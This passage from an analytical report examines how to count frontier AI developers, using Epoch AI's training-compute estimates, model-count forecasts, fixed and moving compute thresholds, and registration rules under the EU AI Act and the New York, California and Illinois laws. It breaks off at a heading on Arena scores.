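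This is too strict for some of them. Inflection reported its own figure, and Epoch AI calculated those for NVIDIA, Aramco and Huawei from model size and data, so the benchmark error doesn't apply to these four. But Aramco and Huawei would drop out if their estimates were little more than 10% too high, and Inflection would drop out if its figure were even slightly too high. Mistral's place is also doubtful, because Epoch AI pieced together its estimates from a reported training cost, chip details and benchmark scores.

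The three leaders with poor data are more likely to belong on the list than their labels suggest. OpenAI would drop off only if all eight of its estimates were too high. Some of them could well be. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used ranges of 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. It is much less likely that all eight are too high, unless Epoch AI made the same mistake in each.

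Correcting errors in the estimates could also lengthen the list. Epoch AI names 22 more models that it believes were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, though it cannot rule out that they exceeded that threshold. One is Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which would become the thirteenth developer if Kling were above the threshold. Another is Seedance, which would not change the count because its developer, ByteDance, is already on the list. Twelve is a reasonable central count, but about five of the 12 developers are so close to the threshold that losing one of them after a shock would be weak evidence of a change at the frontier.

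The count of five is less reliable because its cut-off depends on the estimate for one model, Grok-3. If Grok-3 took 15% more compute than Epoch AI estimates, Google and Meta would fall below the cut-off, leaving three developers. If it took about 45% of the estimate, eight would qualify (own arithmetic). Meta's place is also uncertain because Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI made its estimate, and Meta's largest finished model is below the cut-off. Google's place is more secure than its figure suggests, because the figure is for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, which may well be larger, have no estimates.

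The count of two could be too low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, but tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts the ratio at ten for the main phase of training, which would mean about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips. That target is weaker evidence than a measurement of the compute used.

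However, Epoch AI's own later work also points to the higher figure. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used $200 million as a rough cost for the main phase of GPT-4.5's training and gave about $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. At the same price per operation, $200 million would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic). OpenAI was therefore quite possibly a third developer above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025.

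### DeepSeek and GPT-5

A second problem is that training compute does not always match capability, which better estimates would not solve. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the list of 12, but in February 2025 its R1 model scored 1,400 on the Arena, five points behind the leading American model, OpenAI's o1, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

R1 has about 37 billion active parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the main phase of training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (own arithmetic). Even 2.2 times that would be below the threshold, so measurement error does not explain DeepSeek's absence from the list. Yet R1 came within five points of the best Arena score with about a third of the compute needed to get on the list. Arena voters may overlook differences that show up on harder tasks, but a count of frontier developers that leaves out DeepSeek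 still misses something important.

A developer can also rank high on compute but lower on capability. Meta is among the five developers with the most compute, but as of March 2026 its best Arena score was 1,335, behind DeepSeek's 1,424 and Mistral's 1,416. More generally, the biggest models were often not the best ones. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold every year.

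Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it outperformed the older model on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have given OpenAI reason to doubt that size alone was enough.

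### What reinforcement learning does to the measure

The explanation lies in how developers divide a model's training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, each attempt is scored, and the model is adjusted to make good attempts more likely. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

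Epoch AI's rough estimate is that these methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of about ten and get the same performance, though the saving differs between benchmarks. In its example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million.

A change this large makes all the estimation methods less reliable. A reasoning model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train could match the benchmark scores of an older model that took 5 × 10^25, which would put it on the wrong side of the threshold (own arithmetic). For this reason, Epoch AI does not use benchmarks to estimate these models' training compute. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3, without a number, because it thinks OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

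Part of the improvement also comes from inference compute, the operations a model performs while answering a question. A developer can raise a score without further training by paying to run the model for longer on each question. A count of training FLOP does not include this compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes operations harder to count. The model generates attempts at about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning from an attempt takes about six more. A token the model learns from therefore takes about eight operations per parameter in total, and one from a discarded attempt takes about two (own arithmetic). To use the formula, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the developer generated and how many it discarded.

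Using the hardware formula requires similar inside knowledge, because chips perform fewer operations per hour during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. In a study of research spending, Epoch AI assumed utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15 to 35% for pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that split its chip time equally between the two would perform a third of its operations in reinforcement learning (own arithmetic). A FLOP count therefore understates the share of hardware a developer has moved to reinforcement learning.

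Estimates also depend on which compute is included. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. With those included, GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the smaller one's total.

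After a shock, the size of a developer's largest training run can be a misleading sign of its progress. Suppose a developer runs short of money, cancels a very large training run and uses its existing chips for reinforcement learning on last year's model. Its largest run is no bigger than before, which the theory in the previous section treats as a sign of a slowdown, but its best model may keep improving at the same rate. OpenAI made a similar move in 2025, during an investment boom. Epoch AI attributes the move to competition, especially from Anthropic's better coding models, which left OpenAI no time to apply the new methods to a larger model.

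Epoch AI expected the disruption to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in about eight months (own arithmetic), and further growth at the same pace would require larger training budgets. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but there is no public estimate of its training compute to test the prediction against.

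### Missing estimates for 2026

Epoch AI's table still listed 33 models on 24 November 2026. It did not include Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. A chart in the AI Index, based on Epoch AI's data from February 2026, shows both Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If Qwen3-Max took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, Alibaba also belongs on the list of developers.

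Epoch AI still tracks new models and aims to add major releases to its database within two weeks. Its *AI scaling* put the database at more than 3,700 models in late November. Less than two weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, *Data Insights* gave it a score of 166, the highest on Epoch AI's capability index. But Epoch AI's public summaries contain no training-compute figure for GPT-6 Astra or any other closed frontier model released in 2026. Commentators have guessed, without figures from the developers, that some of these models took more than 10^27 FLOP to train.

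The gap exists because developers now publish less about their models. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, training data size and training duration for several of their largest models. Outsiders need the first two to count training operations, and they have to guess the duration if they use the hardware formula instead. Reasoning models have also made benchmark scores a poor substitute for these figures.

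Epoch AI's graphs show only models with training compute estimates, so a developer that stops publishing details looks the same on them as one that stops training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run in December 2026 would be about ten times the size of Grok 4, or roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP (own arithmetic). Either somebody has trained such a model and kept the figure secret, or growth has slowed, and the public record is consistent with both.

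The table is also limited as a measure of consolidation because developers are never removed from it. Inflection will always have two models above 10^25 FLOP, even if the company closes. Epoch AI's own definition of a frontier model, one of the five largest by training compute when released, does not help much because there are always five. To detect an exit, an analyst would have to count only developers that had trained a new model above the threshold within, say, the past year. A count for 2026 would require the compute estimates that are missing.

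## Forecast counts and the choice between fixed and moving thresholds

A count taken after a shock, even a complete count for 2026, is informative only when compared with a baseline, which is an estimate of what the count would have been without the shock. For example, 30 models might have passed 10^26 FLOP a year after a shock, up from 20 before it. If analysts had expected 45 without the shock, the count would be 15 below the baseline even though it had risen.

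Two studies from the spring of 2025 provide baseline forecasts of model counts. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts to the end of 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts to 2030. Both use Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important.

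Neither study forecasts the number of developers, which Epoch AI lists as future work. The difference between counting models and counting developers matters because some developers release far more models than others. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI released 20 notable models in 2025, while xAI and Meta released nine between them. If OpenAI had released half as many, the total would have fallen by 10, which is more than if xAI and Meta had released none (own arithmetic).

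### A forecast that starts from investment

Epoch AI first projects the largest training run of each year from the cost of the hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys and the length of the run. A leading cluster of chips cost roughly $3 billion at the start of 2025. At $36,000 per chip, including networking, that buys about 83,000 Nvidia H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP (this report's arithmetic, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges). Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok-3 is 1.6 times that.

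The other models come from a histogram of past training runs, each measured as a fraction of the largest. A few are close to the largest in size, and many are far smaller. Epoch AI adjusts the histogram so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. It then draws as many models from the histogram as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above the threshold. A model and its later post-trained versions count once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are a single entry.

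Hardware price-performance, the length of the largest run and the historical spread of model sizes are the same in every scenario, though each has an error range. The other three inputs differ between scenarios and make up the first three rows below.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
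| All notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| **Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| **Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends, with the largest training run growing 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, which somewhat resembles a shock, AI progress disappoints, and investment levels off after developers finish the clusters they are already building. Only one or two developers keep spending at the top level, and three models a year come out near the frontier. This is still milder than a crash, since Epoch AI expected a plateau even in this case, and the largest cluster in 2030 would cost ten times as much as the largest at the start of 2025 (own arithmetic).

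The number of models above 10^26 FLOP rises sixfold in three years, from about 10 to 61. At a rate of three a year, models near the frontier can account for at most nine of the 51 additions (own arithmetic). The rest are smaller models and models from smaller developers, which cross the threshold long after the leading developers did. By 2029, the largest training run in this scenario exceeds 10^28 FLOP, more than a hundred times the threshold.

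A count of 61 would be far below the forecast of 235, but the reason would be unclear from the count alone because the conservative scenario lowers investment, the number of models near the frontier and the total number of models together. Epoch AI chose this combination to get the lowest plausible count, and remarked that low investment together with high concentration "isn't necessarily likely". To separate a slowdown from consolidation, one would want a scenario in which investment stalls but every developer survives and another in which investment booms but only two developers are left, but Epoch AI reports neither.

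In its sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, the forecast count of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily in the early years on how many models are near the largest run. By 2030 that number matters relatively little, because the leading models are so far beyond the threshold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes a worse measure of concentration the longer it stays in use.

Epoch AI also tested its method by fitting the model to data up to 2022 and predicting how many new models would exceed each threshold in 2024. The predictions missed by five models on average across the four highest thresholds, and by 8.5 when the data stopped at 2019. These results are decent, particularly since the longer forecast began before GPT-3. But for this test Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment. The test therefore gives little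 reason to trust the link between investment and model counts, which is the part a shock would affect.

An average error of five models is also large relative to the number of models near the frontier. Working back from 11 models in 2030, the median scenario implies about seven in 2026, compared with three in the conservative scenario (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough because Epoch AI ran the test on fixed thresholds, but a difference of four models could easily be forecasting error.

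### A forecast that starts from total compute

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of 6.3-fold, the past growth of training compute in the database, and 3.4-fold, from a forecast by Romeo Dean for the AI 2027 project. They give Dean's figure three times the weight and acknowledge that this choice is subjective. They assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

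They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes, using a pattern they found in the data for 2017 to 2023:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, and A(m) is the share of all training compute used by models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was always close to 1. If k is exactly 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest run use 10% of all training compute, and larger models use the other 90%.

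The remaining unknown is the size of the largest run. Kumar and Manning express it as a share, s, of the year's training compute for released models, and treat this largest-run share as a measure of concentration. If the largest run takes 50% of the compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, while a share of 5% allows up to twenty. For 2025 to 2028 they draw s at random between 5% and 50%, favoring low values because they expect more developers to reach the frontier. They run the whole model 1,000 times.

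*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148). It also forecasts how many models released each year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median for this moving threshold stays between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, and the yearly 90% intervals together span 6 to 35.

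This stability is less informative than it looks. Call the year's training compute T. Models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 0.9T between them, and a typical one uses sT/√10, the geometric middle of that range. The number of such models is therefore roughly:

n ≈ 0.9T ÷ (sT/√10) ≈ 2.8/s

T cancels out, so the count depends only on the largest-run share, s (own derivation, following a worked example in the paper). A share of 5% gives about 57 models and a share of 50% about six. The middle of the paper's assumed range, around 16%, gives 18, a little above the forecast. Kumar and Manning draw s from the same range every year, so the forecast was almost bound to stay level. It is a fair baseline if the industry's concentration doesn't change, but it is not evidence that concentration will stay the same.

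The same formula explains why their median forecast falls from 31 models in 2024 to 14 in 2025 even though no developer leaves. For 2024 they set the largest run to the size of GPT-4o, which took about 10% of that year's training compute. From 2025 they use random draws, most of which are higher.

The largest-run share is a very erratic measure of real concentration. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in the database for 2020, and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022. Gemini Ultra accounted for 37% in 2023 (own arithmetic from the paper's totals), and the largest run's share fell to 10% in 2024. Read literally, these shares leave room for two developers in 2020, six in 2022, two in 2023 and ten in 2024. The industry is unlikely to have changed that much from year to year. The share depends on the size of a single model and on a total that leaves out every model without a compute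 estimate.

The share rises with some kinds of consolidation. If six developers each make one run of equal size, the share is 17%, and if they merge in pairs and pool their chips, it rises to 33%. But if the leader runs short of money and cancels its biggest run while the others continue theirs, the share falls, which would look like an increase in competition (own example and arithmetic).

Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it seems because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Four of the 24 counts were zeros that the model treated as certain. Intervals of the right width would normally miss two or three counts, so these intervals may be too wide.

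### How each threshold reacts to a shock

In a hypothetical example, six developers have largest runs of 10, 6, 4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, in units of 10^26 FLOP. Three of them are above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the same three are above a moving threshold of a tenth of the largest run.

In the normal case, every developer's largest run grows fivefold in a year. In a slowdown, the top three developers cannot afford bigger runs, but the smaller three keep growing theirs. In a consolidation, the developers whose largest runs are 6 and 0.8 shut down. The table shows the results after a year, counting only surviving developers (own example and arithmetic).

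| Outcome | Largest runs after a year | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Developers above a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 50, 30, 20, 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 3 |
| **Consolidation only** | 50, 20, 3, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Slowdown only** | 10, 6, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| **Both** | 10, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 4 |

The fixed-threshold count rises from three in every row. It reaches six with or without a slowdown, so it doesn't show the pace of progress. In the consolidation rows, the count rises even though two developers close, because smaller developers cross the threshold. The exits are visible only because the count ends below the baseline of six. Both forecasts count models cumulatively, which makes them even less sensitive to exits.

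The moving-threshold count falls when consolidation is the only change and rises when only the leaders slow down, so it can give some warning of consolidation. But it also rises in the last row, where two developers have closed. If all six developers stopped growing at once, the count would stay at three.

A moving threshold can also exclude developers that are doing as well as before. Before Grok-3, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run in Epoch AI's table was 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which all 12 developers clear. Grok-3 raised the threshold about ninefold, and by mid-2025 only five cleared it (own arithmetic). The other seven dropped out because xAI had built a very large cluster. Anyone who publishes a moving-threshold count should therefore also report the size of the largest run.

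The count also varies widely in normal times. Kumar and Manning found 7 models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The count fell 42% from 2021 to 2023 (own arithmetic), even as Inflection and Mistral were entering the industry. With this much variation, a real consolidation would be hard to detect. Their forecast for 2026 has a median of 15 and a 90% interval of 6 to 29. If half the expected models failed to appear, the count would be seven or eight, still inside the interval.

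Narrowing the band to within about a factor of three of the largest training run does not help, because the median is then only six to eight models a year and the intervals span 2 to 17. Counting developers instead of models would remove the variation from release habits, but a sudden jump by the leader would still affect the count.

### The forecasts against later counts

For the end of 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast 45 models above 10^25 FLOP (interval 32 to 64) and seven above 10^26 (interval 3 to 11). Epoch AI expected about ten above 10^26 by then. Its table has 33 models above 10^25, or 34 with Grok 4. Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 are above 10^26, as is GPT-4.5 if the larger estimates of its compute are right. These totals are near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's intervals, but they are minimums because the table stops in mid-2025.

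The moving-threshold count is lower still. Taking Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 as the largest known run gives a cut-off of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Among finished models from 2025 with a published estimate, Grok-3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 are above the cut-off and Claude Sonnet 4 is exactly at it, so the count is four or five. Kumar and Manning's median for the year was 14, and their interval began at seven. The low count is more likely due to missing data than to a much more concentrated frontier, since several models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o3, have no numerical estimate.

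The forecasts for the end of 2026 are 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 51 to 119, and between 24 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP. There is no public count to compare them with. Comparing the table's 33 models with the forecast of 77 would wrongly suggest that more than half the expected models never appeared.

Some of the forecasts' assumptions are easier to check. Epoch AI now estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly above the 4.6-fold growth in its median scenario. Because this estimate is an average over the whole period, it would be slow to reflect a recent change.

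The total number of models has grown less than the 18% a year assumed in Epoch AI's median scenario. Stanford HAI counts 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 102 in 2025. The two series differ because Stanford HAI includes models without a compute estimate, and counts for recent years may rise as the database adds older models. Epoch AI thought missing data explained most of an earlier decline. If the total really is flat, the median forecast was too high before any shock, and an analyst who relied on it would blame a shock for a shortfall that had already begun.

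Kumar and Manning's figure of 40% for training released models also looks high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The final runs that produced released models took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI. Their share of all compute spending, including what these companies spend to serve customers, would be lower still. However, final runs use chips more efficiently than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

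A lower training share would reduce the fixed-threshold forecasts but barely change the moving-threshold forecast, where total compute cancels out. The effect is moderate. When Kumar and Manning tried a share of 70 to 90%, their median for models above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 rose from 81 to 105. Their original assumptions gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, so an error in the training share may have offset another error.

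Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models at 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with an interval that includes zero. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. He said such a run would need at least 200,000 chips for months, and OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for experiments and for serving users. He made that estimate well before lenders became nervous in the autumn of 2026, so if no developer has made such a run by December 2026, a shortage of chips would be enough to explain it, even if developers had no trouble raising money.

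## Official registers and lists of signatories

Several governments now require some developers to declare when a model has passed a fixed threshold. These declarations could eventually make up for some of the compute estimates missing for 2026. As of early December, no authority seems to have published how many models developers have reported to the European Union, how many developers have registered in New York, or how many firms the laws of California and Illinois cover. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to an official estimate, saying that one chapter concerns only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

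### What developers declare in Europe

According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. A developer planning a large enough run may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends, well before the model appears on any leaderboard.

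The notification must show that the model meets the condition, so the Commission should receive at least some information about training compute. The public will see much less. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it must also protect trade secrets. The list is organized by model, so an analyst would have to group the entries by developer, as with Epoch AI's table.

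Such a list would not match the compute threshold exactly. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and if the Commission agrees, the model stays off the list. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, which could add a capable model trained below the threshold, such as DeepSeek's R1.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The list may be late. Press reports give examples instead of totals. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as makers of models that the rules cover.

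### What developers declare in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European one. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

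The compute total in the New York text includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the definition by moving its chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The text defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner. Amazon's revenue therefore doesn't count towards Anthropic's, but SpaceX's counts towards xAI's.

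The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that California requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law firm Jones Walker says the state's Office of Emergency Services handles oversight. California does not appear to keep a register, so an outsider would have to count the frameworks on developers' websites. That count could be too high, because a developer may publish a framework without having passed 10^26 FLOP. The New York legislature observed that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

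New York goes further and requires large frontier developers to register. The state opened a portal on 10 November 2026, and firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic must use it by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what they must file:

- the developer's identity, every name it does business under, and its addresses
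- if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the past five years
- if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, only those who own at least 50% of the developer
- three contacts for official inquiries

From 1 January 2027, the state's new AI office, DIGIT, must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, so there is no official number yet. *New York RAISE Act*, a National Law Review compliance guide, describes the portal as already live but gives no number either.

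The list should be more useful than its short legal description suggests, because public estimates put only xAI, Anthropic and possibly OpenAI above 10^26 FLOP by mid-2025. If Google, Meta or Microsoft registers, outsiders will have good evidence that it has trained a model with that much compute or started to, but they won't know whether the model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP or fifty times as much.

Every three months, DIGIT will also receive a summary of the catastrophic risks from each large developer's internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from New York's public-records law, so officials will know more than the public about who is still active. Failing to file the registration statement costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest firm that must register (own arithmetic). Other penalties can also apply, and the firm cannot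 legally operate its model in New York without a current statement.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers reports that it resembles California's law and adds independent audits of safety compliance. The article mentions no register, but if the audits are published, analysts could also use them to count covered developers. One count of published documents may be enough for California and New York, because Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

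### Voluntary lists

Signatories of voluntary commitments are much easier to count, because governments and companies like to announce them. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for work on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors.

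The table compares these lists with the developers that Epoch AI credits with a model above 10^25 FLOP. The Forum and Seoul columns show the names as of May 2024.

| Developer | Epoch AI's table | EU Code, September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| xAI | yes | safety chapter only | no | yes | yes |
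| Meta | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| NVIDIA | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Inflection, Zhipu | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Number of other names | 0 | 15 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **22** | **6** | **16** | **6** |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every column. The Forum and the White House accord each list six names, but only four names are on both. The two lists have different entry conditions, so finding six names in 2024 and six in 2026 is not evidence that nothing changed.

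The EU Code has the most names because any provider of a general-purpose model can sign it, however small the model. Seventeen of its 22 signatories are not in Epoch AI's table, and seven of the table's 12 developers have not signed (own comparison). Some of those seven may have no reason to sign because they do not sell in Europe. Meta sells there but declined to sign.

The Code's total has also fallen by four or five in the thirteen months since its launch in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories. The exact drop depends on whether the 26 included xAI. This is very weak evidence of consolidation at the frontier, because Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which Kroet named at the launch, are still on the list, and the departure of a small software firm need not affect who trains the largest models. The length of a voluntary list can also change because a company dislikes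 the terms or a government presses companies to sign.

### A merger

Suppose a publicly traded developer, A, has revenue of $20 billion, and a private developer, B, has $300 million. Both have trained models using more than 10^26 FLOP. In March 2027, A buys B and keeps it as a subsidiary.

Before the purchase, only A has to register in New York, because B's revenue is too low. Afterwards the two are affiliates with combined revenue far above $500 million, so B also becomes a large frontier developer. If B files its own statement, the register grows from one name to two, even though the number of independent developers has fallen from two to one. DIGIT might accept a joint statement instead, since the law's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. Until DIGIT decides, an analyst should group the names by controlling owner before counting them.

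If B had revenue of $800 million, A and B would both already be on the register. The purchase would change B's list of owners, a material change that requires a new statement naming A as the majority owner. The register would still list two companies unless A closed B as a separate company. The merger would therefore show up in the ownership details, which the law does not clearly require DIGIT to publish.

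Minority stakes are even harder to follow. A private developer has to name anyone with 5%, but a publicly traded one has to name only holders of at least 50%. If a private developer listed its shares on a stock exchange, its next statement could leave out an investor who still held 15%.

The European list would show even less, because B's models would stay on it under either company's name. Article 52 does not require a new notification when ownership changes. Real deals are often less clear-cut than this one, particularly when the buyer hires the staff and licenses the technology instead of buying the company.

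### A closure, and a fall in revenue

Suppose an independent developer, C, registers in New York in December 2026 and shuts down the following March. The law requires renewal every two years but has no rule for removing a developer that closes. Unless DIGIT removes C on its own initiative, C could stay listed until December 2028, 21 months after closing. Officials should notice much sooner, because National Law Review reports that the quarterly risk summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so C would have missed a deadline by the end of April 2027.

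The European Commission's general duty to keep its list up to date might be enough for it to remove C's models. But Article 52's only reassessment procedure covers models that the Commission designated itself, and a developer that no longer exists is unlikely to request a reassessment.

A developer that leaves the frontier without shutting down is harder to detect. If C stops training models but keeps selling last year's, it still "has trained" a frontier model and still operates one in New York, so it must stay registered as long as it passes the revenue test. The register would therefore still include C after it had left the frontier, as Epoch AI's table would.

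The revenue test can cause the opposite error. Suppose developer D's revenue falls from $700 million in 2026 to $400 million in 2027 because its customers cut spending after a shock, but D keeps training models above 10^26 FLOP with money from its investors. From January 2028 it is no longer a large frontier developer and need not renew its registration. A laboratory inside Google or Meta would meet the test even if it earned nothing, because its parent's revenue counts. After a shock, the register could therefore lose independent developers that were still training and keep subsidiaries that had stopped. This matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic than for smaller firms and for newcomers that spend heavily before they have much to sell.

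Transparency reports are a better official source for exits. In New York, every frontier developer has to publish one when it releases a new frontier model, whatever its revenue. Counting developers that had done so in the past twelve months would include D and eventually drop C. The law also requires reports on modified versions of older models, which an analyst would need to leave out. The analyst might also include models below the threshold by mistake, because the reports need not state training compute and an ordinary system card, the technical document that many developers publish with a model, can serve as one.

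### Developers outside these laws

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Neither law therefore covers a developer that trains in China and serves only Chinese customers, even if it has the best model in the world. But New York's law may cover a Chinese developer whose open-weight model New Yorkers can download, because its definition of deploying includes making a model available to others for copying.

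ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu are a quarter of the developers in Epoch AI's table, so leaving out firms like these could change a count a lot. Research at accredited New York universities is also exempt, and the state's definition of a "person" excludes government bodies. A company that builds a model in Asia and uses it only internally there might never appear on either list.

Developers can also move out of a law's reach. If one stopped selling in Europe to save money after a shock, its next model would not have to appear on the Commission's list, even if the developer were still training at the same scale. An analyst should check whether a missing developer is still releasing new models elsewhere before recording an exit.

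## Score gaps between leading developers

A developer can stay on an official register long after its models have fallen far behind. Test scores help reveal this because they show how close each developer is to the leader, and outsiders can track them without knowing how much compute anyone used. But gaps on the two main scales, the Arena score and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), are easy to misread.

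### How votes become an Arena score

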